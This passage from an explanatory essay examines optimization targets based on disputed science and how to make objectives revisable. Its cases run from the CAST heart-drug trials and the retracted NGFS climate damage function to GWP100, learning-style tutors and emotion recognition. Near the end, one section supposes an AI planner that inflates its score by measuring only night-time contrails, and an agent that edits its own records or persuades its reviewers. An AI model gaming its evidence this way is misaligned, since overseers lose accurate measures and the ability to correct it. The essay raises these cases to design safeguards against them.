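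The disastrous results for encainide and flecainide didn't immediately end the belief in the target. The investigators stopped giving those two drugs in April 1989 but continued with a third, moricizine, which had seemed safer. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1991.

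Encainide's manufacturer withdrew it in 1991, but doctors still use flecainide for other rhythm problems in people without serious heart damage. The journalist Thomas Moore estimated in *Deadly Medicine* (1995) that drugs of this type had killed tens of thousands of Americans. He extrapolated from trial results to everyone who took the drugs, so his estimate is much less certain than the trial's count of deaths.

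### Climate damages in central banks' scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test how climate change might affect them. The scenarios need a *damage function*, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. For the fifth edition of the scenarios, the NGFS took this formula from a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

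| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 17, 2024 | *Nature* publishes the study |
| November 5, 2024 | The NGFS publishes scenarios based on it |
| August 6, 2025 | *Nature* publishes the first of two critiques, and the researchers release a revised analysis |
| Later in August 2025 | *Nature* publishes the second critique |
| December 3, 2025 | The researchers retract the study |
| End of 2026 | Planned date for NGFS scenarios with a new method |

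The original study projected that climate change would leave global income 19 percent lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be. The new NGFS damage estimates were three times as large as its earlier ones, according to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*.

The first critique, by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, identified errors in Uzbekistan's economic data for 1995 to 1999. The study had projected a 62 percent loss of global output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies. Without Uzbekistan, its estimate was close to those of the earlier studies (Retraction Watch, 2025). In the second critique, Christof Schötz argued that the study treated neighboring regions as independent evidence, although the output of regions in the same economy tends to rise and fall together. Once he corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically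 significant.

The researchers corrected the Uzbek data, limited the influence of other anomalies and allowed for correlations between nearby regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives a new mid-century estimate of 17 percent. The estimated annual loss fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, still about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, so the researchers retracted the study and planned to submit a new version for review.

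The NGFS was quick to warn users but slow to replace the formula. It issued a warning in August 2025, while noting that the revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when interpreting the scenarios, and announced a new scientific advisory committee. It left the new formula to the next edition, which follows a two-year cycle according to PIK's *NGFS VI*, so users would have to wait until about 16 months after the first critique.

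A separate NGFS note lists the affected outputs of the fifth edition:

- everything in the "Integrated Physical Damages" scenarios from REMIND-MAgPIE, a model of the economy, energy and land use
- all results labeled "physical" or "combined" from NiGEM, a model of national economies
- later calculations of lost output that use the formula, labeled "Kotz-Wenz"

Results that cover only the costs of moving away from fossil fuels are unaffected, except those in the integrated scenarios. The short-term scenarios and earlier editions are also unaffected. A bank that had recorded which outputs it used could therefore work out which calculations to repeat.

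The NGFS scenarios fit the definition of an optimizer less well than the transplant list, because the NGFS doesn't choose actions by their score on the damage estimate. The integrated scenarios come closest, because REMIND searches for the path with the highest economic welfare and climate damages affect that path. An error in the damage formula can therefore change the recommended path as well as the reported losses. If the estimated losses were too high, banks could also have been too reluctant to lend in hot countries, but no published account documents such harm.

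"Discredited" fits the study as published, which its own researchers withdrew, but not the claim that climate change will do serious economic damage, which other studies support. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* similarly separates the dispute over the figure from the threat itself. The size of the error is still unsettled. The researchers' revision lowers the mid-century estimate by only about a tenth, and it had not passed peer review when they retracted the study. The first critique suggests a much larger reduction by 2100. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. Until reviewers settle these points, "retracted and under revision" is more accurate than "discredited".

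### How 100 years became the standard

To trade reductions in methane against reductions in CO2, governments need to know how many tonnes of CO2 a tonne of methane is worth. In its first report in 1990, the IPCC calculated global warming potentials over 20, 100 and 500 years. It called the three horizons "candidates for discussion" and attached no special significance to any of them. In 1997 the countries negotiating the Kyoto Protocol chose 100 years, and the 100-year global warming potential (GWP100) has been the standard ever since. The physicist Keith Shine, who had worked on the 1990 report, later described this as an "inadvertent consensus".

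The optimizer is a carbon market or a government looking for the cheapest way to cut emissions. Suppose a company can repair gas leaks for $600 per tonne of methane or buy CO2 reductions for $25 per tonne. The table shows how the decision depends on how many tonnes of CO2 the rules count as equivalent to one tonne of methane.

| CO2-equivalent of a tonne of methane | Cost of repair per tonne | Repair the leaks? |
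|---|---|---|
| 21 (100 years, as used under Kyoto until 2012) | $28.57 | No |
| 25 (100 years, IPCC estimate of 2007) | $24.00 | Yes |
| About 80 (20 years) | $7.50 | Yes |

The first two rows show a factual estimate that had become outdated. The IPCC raised its figure for methane in 2001 and again in 2007, but the accounting rules for Kyoto's first period, from 2008 to 2012, kept the 1995 figure. This gave countries a stable target but undervalued methane by current science. The third row reflects a value judgment about how soon warming matters.

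The IPCC wrote in 2013 that there was no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other horizons. Still, when Katsumasa Tanaka and colleagues calculated in 2021 which methane values would meet the Paris temperature goals at the lowest total cost, they found that the 100-year metric, GWP100, approximates those values well for the next few decades. Much of the methane emitted now will have broken down before temperatures peak, so setting a high value today would mean spending money to cut emissions that hardly affect the peak. The best value changes as the peak approaches, and they suggest that governments review the metric as part of their regular assessments of progress.

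Other researchers disagree about the goal the metric should serve. Sam Abernethy and Robert Jackson argued in 2022 that the time horizon should end when the world is expected to reach its temperature limit. For 1.5 °C they put that date at 2045, which gave a horizon of 24 years and a methane value of 75. Tanaka's calculation minimizes cost, while theirs matches the horizon to the date of the limit, so more data on methane would not resolve the disagreement.

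GWP100 therefore became locked in, but it has not been shown to be a mistake. Governments kept it as the default for decades with little justification, though later analysis provided a fairly good one. Any harm is hard to identify because it depends on which time horizon one thinks they should have used. For contrails, the comparison of nine metrics found that the time horizon seldom changes whether a detour helps.

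### Tutoring software and learning styles

Many teachers believe that students learn better when lessons match their learning style, for example with diagrams for "visual" learners and text for "verbal" ones. Some software developers built this idea into their systems. In 1999 Curtis Carver and colleagues at the US Military Academy described a computer course that gave students a learning-style questionnaire and then put the materials expected to suit each student first. The system followed written rules and used no trained AI.

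In 2017, Jason Bernard and colleagues trained neural networks to identify students' learning styles from their behavior in an online course, such as how long they spent on examples or exercises. That same year, Keeley Crockett and colleagues used decision trees to do something similar for an automated tutor that holds conversations. Both groups judged their programs by how well the predictions matched students' answers to a questionnaire, so a program could reach 100 percent accuracy without helping anyone learn.

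To show that matching instruction to learning style helps, researchers must find that the best method for one group isn't the best for another. Suppose visual learners score 80 with diagrams and 70 with text, while verbal learners score 75 with diagrams and 65 with text. Diagrams are better for both groups, so a tutor gains nothing by sorting the students.

Kenneth Kavale and Steven Forness reviewed 39 studies in 1987 and found little benefit from matching teaching to students' learning styles. In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues concluded that hardly any studies had tested the theory suitably, and that several of the suitable tests contradicted it. The evidence has since become slightly less one-sided. Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger combined 21 studies in 2024 and found a small average benefit. But only 26 percent of the learning measures showed the pattern the theory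 requires, in which each group does better with its own method, and they judged the benefits too small and infrequent to justify the effort.

The trained systems of 2017 came out nine years after the best-known critique. Most of the published examples are research prototypes, and these studies don't show whether the software harmed students or how many people used it. The most likely harm is wasted effort, though a tutoring program that kept giving "visual" learners fewer texts might also deprive them of reading practice. Nobody has made a general correction comparable to the transplant network's ban, so research groups can still train a new program on the same questionnaire.

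### Emotion recognition from faces

Emotion-recognition software is the clearest case of AI trained toward a disputed target. Developers pay people to label photographs of faces with emotions such as anger, happiness and sadness, then train a program to reproduce the labels. Many of the categories come from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from the late 1960s that a few basic emotions have the same facial expressions in every culture.

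A program trained on faces labeled by emotion learns which emotion the labelers see in a face. In AffectNet, a large collection of labeled faces from 2017, two people who labeled the same images agreed only about 60 percent of the time. The labels also do not show whether the person in the photograph felt the emotion.

In 1994 James Russell criticized the evidence for universal expressions in detail. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who had started with different views, reviewed the research and concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to emotions. For instance, people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache.

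Suppose an employee is angry 5 percent of the time, and scowls in 30 percent of the angry moments and 5 percent of the others. Software that detected scowls perfectly would miss 70 percent of the angry moments. An employer who treated each scowl as anger would be wrong about 76 percent of them. Better training on labeled faces wouldn't help, because the software already detects scowls perfectly.

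The theory that facial expressions of emotion are universal still has defenders. In a 2021 study, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to examine 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sporting events. But the network had learned its categories from people's ratings, and an association across millions of videos doesn't make it safe to infer one person's feelings from one face. The theory is still contested, but it has much stronger support than the confident use of emotion-recognition software on individuals.

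Microsoft began offering emotion recognition to software developers in 2015, 21 years after Russell's criticism. In June 2022 it closed the feature to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, among other reasons. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its video interviews. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

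The evidence of harm is thinner than in the medical cases. Lauren Rhue tested two commercial programs in 2018 on photographs of professional basketball players. One rated Black players as angrier than white players with similar smiles, and the other rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Her test established bias in the programs' output but did not measure how many people lost a job or faced suspicion because of it. There was also no equivalent of the waiting-time credits, and creating one would be hard without records of who had been assessed and how the software had rated them.

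### Delays and their causes

The length of a delay depends on which publication counts as the first serious doubt.

| Case | Early doubt | Major challenge | Change of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney multiplier | 2008 | 2019 | US transplant ban in July 2022 |
| Suppressing extra heartbeats | 1983 | 1989 | Two drugs stopped in April 1989, a third in 1991 |
| Climate damage function | August 2025 | December 2025 | Replacement planned for the end of 2026 |
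| GWP100 | 1990 | 2013 | None |
| Learning styles | 1987 | 2008 | No general change |
| Emotion recognition | 1994 | 2019 | Microsoft's withdrawal from 2022, EU ban in 2025 |

The kidney multiplier lasted 14 years after the early doubts about it. Microsoft gave up emotion recognition 28 years after the early doubts, although it had sold the feature for only seven of those years. Both were dropped about three years after the major challenges to them. The time from the major challenge is probably the fairer test of how an institution responds, because early doubts often come from small studies that not every institution can reasonably be expected to act on.

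In several cases, the system appeared to work because people regularly checked only its target, not the result that mattered. Doctors saw fewer extra heartbeats but had no comparison group for judging the treatment's effect on deaths. Transplant programs used estimated glomerular filtration rate and seldom measured it directly.

Researchers also tested some targets against the data that had produced them. The American study that supported the kidney multiplier used the same data as the equation's developers, learning-style programs had to match a questionnaire, and emotion-recognition systems had to match their labels. Such tests can find mistakes in a program or formula, but not in the idea behind the labels. The South African study was more informative because it measured GFR in people whose data had not been used to develop the equation.

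Shared standards are hard for one user to change alone. If one country measured methane's warming effect over 20 years and the rest over 100, it would be hard to compare their promises or trade reductions between them. A laboratory that dropped the race multiplier before its neighbors could give a patient a different diagnosis from a nearby hospital. This is a legitimate reason to wait for agreement, but it also lets each user blame the others for the delay.

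Responsibility was also often divided. Researchers published the kidney equation, laboratories calculated with it, and the transplant network used the results. The network could ban the multiplier only for transplant purposes, and it acted after a task force from two other organizations recommended a replacement. The climate scenarios had a single publisher with numbered editions, which is probably why users received a warning within weeks and a precise list of affected outputs. The publisher's two-year cycle was then the main cause of delay.

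Replacing a target can also harm people. The new kidney equation changes the diagnoses of millions of people, and its critics include doctors who worry about Black patients' access to drugs. A long debate is therefore more understandable here than it would be for the heart drugs, where investigators could simply stop treatment and had strong evidence that doing so would save lives.

Unlike the other targets, the climate damage function failed because it was adopted too quickly. Following its policy of using the most recent science, the NGFS adopted it less than seven months after publication, before other economists had published their checks. A designer who worried only about lock-in would favor faster updating, which introduced the error in this case.

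### How far the cases generalize

These six cases were chosen because something went wrong, or seemed to, so they can't show how often targets fail. They might come from a hundred targets based on disputed science or from ten thousand. Successes attract less attention. For example, doctors also treat high blood pressure by adjusting drugs until the pressure falls, and randomized trials since the 1960s have shown that this prevents strokes. Someone who knew only about CAST might wrongly conclude that adjusting treatment to improve a measurement is usually a mistake.

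The selection also distorts the delays. A target that critics challenged and researchers quickly fixed seldom becomes well known, so the average delay among famous cases is probably too long. On the other hand, a mistaken target that nobody has questioned yet doesn't appear at all.

The cases provide little evidence on whether trained AI is more prone to lock-in than an institution. The best evidence of harm comes from CAST, in which doctors adjusted doses by hand, and from the kidney formula, which anyone could work out on a pocket calculator. For the two kinds of trained system, there is good evidence that the target was doubtful but no comparable count of the people affected. Microsoft's withdrawal suggests that the single owner of a widely used model can remove a mistaken target quickly, but one company's decision is weak evidence for a general rule.

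A single well-documented case can still disprove a universal claim. CAST showed that improving a reliable predictor of death does not always reduce deaths, and the waiting-time credits showed that past errors in a formula can sometimes be repaired. Estimating how common such failures are would require choosing a list of targets before anyone knows which will fail and following all of them for years.

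## Building an objective that can be revised

Both corrections depended on records. The transplant network could credit patients for lost time only where old test results survived, and banks knew which results to recalculate because the NGFS had listed them.

An objective is revisable if people can find a faulty figure, change it everywhere the system uses it, and work out which past decisions it affected. The designer has to provide records, a single definition of each figure that every part of the system shares, and a schedule of reviews. Some events should trigger an earlier review, and a named person or body needs the authority to change the figures.

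### A record for every figure

The record for the factor of 0.42 in the American Airlines trial's planner might look like this. The last three entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Contrail forcing adjustment, version 1 |
| Value | 0.42 |
| Meaning | Ratio of effective to ordinary radiative forcing |
| Type | Scientific estimate |
| Source | Assessment of aviation's climate effects, 2021 |
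| Rival values | 0.37 and 0.66, from two related climate models |
| Used in | Contrail cost in the route planner |
| Next review | January 2028 |
| Early review if | A new assessment appears, or the publisher corrects or retracts this one |
| Owner | The airline's head of climate science |

Without the entry that explains what the number means, an engineer might replace 0.42 with the efficacy of 0.21 and not realize that the new figure also includes how surface temperature responds. The $50 price and the 100-year horizon need separate records that mark them as value choices and name a different owner.

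The planner should log the version of each record it used for every flight. If someone later finds a mistake in version 1, they can search the log for the routes that relied on it.

### One definition at every stage

Records are less useful if different parts of a system calculate the same quantity in different ways. *Metric Aggregation Divergence* (Zhang, Nie and Zhao, 2026) examines this problem in software that tests policies by simulation. One stage searches for good policies, another selects the best one, and a third calculates how certain the result is. Programmers often write these stages separately, and each may turn a simulation into a score in whatever way is convenient.

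Suppose the software compares two fishing policies by the size of the fish stock, in thousands of tonnes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Policy B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 45 | 80 |

A search stage that scores the final year selects B. If the published report defines the objective as the average stock, readers will wrongly believe that B has the higher average. Each stage works correctly by its own definition, so testing them one at a time won't reveal the mismatch.

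Zhang and colleagues ran a simple ecological model 300 times. In 83 percent of runs, the software picked a different policy when the stages used different definitions than when they shared one. In 300 runs of a simulated business, the choice never changed, because ranking policies by their final result or by their average result gave almost the same order. The problem therefore depends on how differently the definitions rank the policies, and running more simulations doesn't fix it.

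They also found three ways of scoring policies in EpidemiOptim, a published toolbox for planning epidemic controls. In a simplified copy of it, scoring at the first and last stages gave different best policies in 64 percent of 500 runs. The practical difference was modest, because all the winning policies used nearly the strongest restrictions available and differed mainly in the threshold for starting them. Part of the disagreement came from switching off random exploration before the final test, which is normal practice.

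In a rerun of a published study of lake pollution, the published policy met the targets for both economic benefit and reliability in 40 percent of simulated futures, while a policy chosen with one shared rule met them in 55 percent. The comparison gives the shared rule some advantage, because that rule selected policies for meeting both targets. The new policy also had a lower reliability score, at 0.90 instead of 1.00.

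The designer can fix this with ordinary software engineering, by writing one function for the measure and having every stage call it. A scientific correction to that function then reaches every stage. Zhang and colleagues found that this design added about 3 percent to the running time. A wrong definition will still affect every stage, so evaluators should keep using other measures as a check, provided they label them.

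### Warning signs and switch points

*Adaptive policy pathways* are plans that set out several possible sequences of actions and the conditions for switching between them. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to the Netherlands, where new climate scenarios forced planners to update their existing plans. The planners began to ask under what conditions a measure would stop working. For example, a dike fails at the same sea level in every scenario, but the date when the sea reaches that level varies.

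Planners call this point of failure an *adaptation tipping point*. They then work backward to find the latest date for a decision:

latest decision date = expected date of the tipping point − time needed to prepare the next action

They monitor *signposts*, such as sea level or the number of times a flood barrier closes, and choose a value of each that will serve as a warning before that date.

London's tidal flood plan, first published in 2012, was an early use of the method. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defense in England, explains in *Taking an adaptive approach* that it checks indicators of change every 5 years and updates the plan every 10. The updates change the deadlines for raising the defenses but not their planned heights. In the first full review, the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend had risen by 3.6 millimeters a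 year since 1990, compared with 1.4 since 1911.

The review led the Environment Agency to move the deadline for raising the defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The agency kept 2070 as the date for replacing or upgrading the barrier, but moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040 to leave more time for planning and approval. Partners had said that responsibilities were unclear, so the new plan states who must deliver each outcome.

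Even 2040 may be too late. The barrier can close about 50 times a year on average before maintenance suffers. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* quoted unnamed officials who expected it to reach that limit by 2035 and thought it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti summarized the report in *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). If the next barrier also takes 30 years from decision to operation, the latest decision date would fall between 2020 and 2030. This rough calculation relies on anonymous estimates, but it shows why reviews should include the time needed to prepare a change.

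Reviews can also run late. The update planned for 2022 came out in April 2023, and the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review, planned for 2025, to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026.

### How strong a warning should be

A signpost that gives early warning may not be the one that persuades people to act. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains that global sea level can reveal a change sooner than flood damage can, because damage also depends on chance storms and new buildings. Officials may still find flood damage more convincing because it is closer to what they care about. The paper recommends monitoring several signposts and allowing for correlations between them.

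Researchers tested some signposts on artificial weather records that assumed 4 °C of warming by 2100. In half of the records, a significant trend in summer dryness appeared between about 2025 and 2035. A significant trend in average summer river flow took about ten years longer to appear. A planner who waited for the second signal would be surer of the trend but would have less time to build new water storage.

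The researchers suggest matching the response to the strength of the signal. A weak signal can prompt research or preparations, while a large investment normally needs a strong one. The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which plans for floods and droughts, commissioned more research but left its plan unchanged after its ten-member Signal Group warned that sea-level rise might accelerate. The warning system lets the programme respond to changes between its reviews, which take place every six years, though some of the people involved had questioned whether it was needed in addition to those reviews.

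A contrail planner could have a similar system. If a credible new estimate of efficacy appeared, the team would use it to rerun the planning for old flights. If an independent model then produced a second estimate, the team would decide whether to change the figure.

There is little evidence yet on how well pathways work. Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers and found 167 with case studies, but many of these were at least partly theoretical. They cite another assessment that found pathways-like planning in only 8 of 61 coastal regions. It's also too early to know whether these plans lead to better decisions, because many of the decisions are decades away.

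### Fisheries management procedures

Fisheries scientists use a stricter method called a *management procedure*, a formula that turns specified data into a catch limit. Scientists first simulate the formula under many rival accounts of the fish population. Governments then choose a version whose results they can accept and use it for several years without reopening the argument over every quota.

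The formula comes with rules for *exceptional circumstances*, meaning events or observations outside the range the scientists tested. These could include a collapse in the number of young fish or the loss of a survey the formula depends on. Scientists check for them regularly. If they find any, they judge how serious the problem is and advise whether to keep the quota, adjust it or rebuild the procedure.

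The international commission for southern bluefin tuna adopted its first working procedure in 2011, when the breeding stock was at roughly 5 percent of its unfished level. The procedure normally set quotas for three years at a time and could change them by at most 3,000 tonnes. By the 2023 assessment the stock had recovered to about 23 percent, partly because of quota cuts made before 2011 and good years for young fish. The annual quota rose from 9,449 tonnes before the procedure to 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026.

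The exceptional-circumstances rules were also used. In the mid-2010s, scientists considered whether unreported catches were larger than the simulations had assumed, and the commission kept the quotas that the formula had produced. The formula lost one of its two main sources of data when the aerial survey of young tuna ended after 2017. In 2019, the commission adopted a new procedure that uses genetic tagging to estimate the number of young fish.

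An optimizer could have the same kind of rule. For example, a contrail planner could return to ordinary routes if satellites stopped supplying data or if observed contrails fell far outside the range its developers had simulated.

### Stability and responsiveness

If an objective changes often, people can't tell whether a better score reflects better results or a new definition. Frequent changes also reward lobbying, because a company that loses one argument can try again a few months later. If the objective rarely changes, a mistake affects more decisions before anyone corrects it.

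The US government's social cost of carbon, its estimate of the damage from a tonne of CO2, shows how unstable such a figure can be. The first Trump administration cut it from about $50 to between $1 and $7, mainly by counting only damage within the United States and giving less weight to future damage. The Biden administration restored a figure of $51 in 2021, and the Environmental Protection Agency raised its own estimate to $190 in 2023. In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using such estimates wherever the law allowed. New research explains part of the rise to $190, but most of the other changes came from value choices.

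An example shows how large a change has to be to be worth making. Suppose a planner uses a figure of 0.42. Its designers think the true value follows a bell curve around 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a new study has an error of the same size. An error of 0.1 in the figure costs $1 million a year, and the cost rises with the square of the error. Changing the figure costs $2 million in testing and recalculation, and the next review is three years away.

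The study is exactly as uncertain as the designers' existing belief, so the best new estimate is halfway between the two. Let c be the current figure, m the new best estimate, k the yearly cost per squared unit of error, T the number of years until the next review and F the cost of changing. The change is worthwhile if

k × T × (m − c)² > F

With these numbers, m must differ from 0.42 by more than 0.082, so the study's result must differ from 0.42 by more than 0.163. A result of 0.22 would exceed this threshold, and the designers should then change the figure to 0.32. The table shows the expected cost of three rules over the three years, in millions of dollars.

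| Rule | If 0.42 is right | If 0.42 is too high by 0.2 | Average over the designers' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Always adopt the study's figure | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Move halfway if the study differs by more than 0.163 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

Always adopting the latest figure is the most expensive rule on average. Even if changes were free, the rule would cost $3 million, the same as never changing, because it replaces one uncertain figure with another. The third rule is cheapest on average, but it does worse than immediate adoption when the current figure is badly wrong.

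The threshold should depend on the situation. If the next review were only one year away, the study would have to differ by 0.283. If a journal retracted the source of the current figure, the designers would be less sure of 0.42, and doubling their standard deviation to 0.20 would lower the threshold to 0.102.

A threshold doesn't stop people from choosing which evidence to present. Suppose 0.42 is correct, but an airline wants a lower figure. One honest study has a 5 percent chance of producing an estimate far enough below 0.42 to trigger a change. If the airline pays for five studies and publishes only the lowest estimate, the chance is 23 percent. The reviewers should therefore either accept only studies whose plans researchers registered before collecting data, or ask for the results of every study.

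Designers can also make changes less disruptive. They can calculate results with both the old and new figures for a year, and recalculate earlier results with the new figures so the series stays comparable. They can keep some parts of the objective fixed and let others change, as the Thames plan does.

### Correcting past decisions

A new figure usually affects only future decisions, so someone has to decide what to do about decisions based on the old one. Some of those can be reversed. For example, a hospital can restore a patient's place in a queue. An airline can't take back the CO2 from a needless detour, but it can correct the climate savings it reported and return any payment it received for them.

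To do this, the airline needs a log of each flight's forecast, the routes the planner considered and the version of each figure. If the log contained only the chosen route, nobody could work out what the planner would have chosen with the right figure.

The people affected also need to know the outcome. Poff describes a 2025 proposal by a committee of the transplant network that would require hospitals to record where they search for old test results, tell every patient whether they found any, and pass on the network's decision within ten business days. Without such rules, a patient can't know whether the hospital searched carefully and found nothing or didn't search at all.

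Designers should decide in advance how far back corrections will apply and who will pay for them, because otherwise the organization that made the mistake has a reason to deny it.

### When an optimizer shapes its own evidence

A review can go wrong if the system influences the data that reviewers use. In predictive policing, for example, software sends patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime, the patrols record more crime there, and the software then sends more patrols. In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that this feedback can concentrate patrols in one of two districts even when their crime rates are almost the same.

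The people a formula regulates can also distort the data it uses. In 2006, reviews of the Japanese market suggested that for many years fishing boats had caught far more southern bluefin tuna than they reported. Scientists had been using the boats' catch rates to estimate the size of the stock, and the finding delayed the adoption of a management procedure. The current procedure still uses catch rates, but also genetic data that don't depend on the boats' reports.

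A capable AI system might influence its evidence without anyone intending it to. Suppose contrails trap 40 gigajoules per kilometer at night and 10 by day, and a planner schedules equal flight distances in each period. The true average is 25. If the planner chooses which contrails to measure and its score is proportional to the measured average, it can raise its score by 60 percent by measuring only night flights, without preventing any more warming.

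In 2020 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues called a learning process *unriggable* if the system's actions can't change what it will learn on average about its objective. Random sampling meets this condition in the contrail example if the planner can't control the random draw or discard results, because the measured average is then expected to be 25 whatever else the planner does. An AI agent that can edit its own records or persuade its reviewers needs stronger safeguards, including a way for outsiders to stop it.

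### A checklist for judging a design

One practical test is to pick a figure, pretend its source has just been retracted, and time how long the team takes to find every decision that relied on it. The checklist covers the other questions a reviewer should ask.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does every figure have a source, a date and a stated meaning? | The code contains a number that nobody can explain. |
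| Are scientific estimates separate from value choices? | One constant combines the two, and nobody knows who made the choice. |
| Has the team tried rival figures? | It can't say which decisions would change. |
| Does every stage use the same definition? | Recalculating the score from the published definition gives a different winner. |
| Is there a date for the next review? | The last review was late, and nobody noticed. |
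| Which events force an early review? | The team learns of a retraction from the news. |
| Is there enough time to act on a warning? | Preparing an alternative takes longer than the warning allows. |
| Who can change the objective? | Two departments each think the other is responsible. |
| How large must a change be? | The figure changes with every new paper, or with every new manager. |
| What happens outside the tested conditions? | The system keeps optimizing as usual. |
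| Can the team recalculate past decisions? | The log contains actions but not the inputs or versions behind them. |
| Who chooses the evidence for a review? | The optimizer, or someone who gains from its score, selects the data. |
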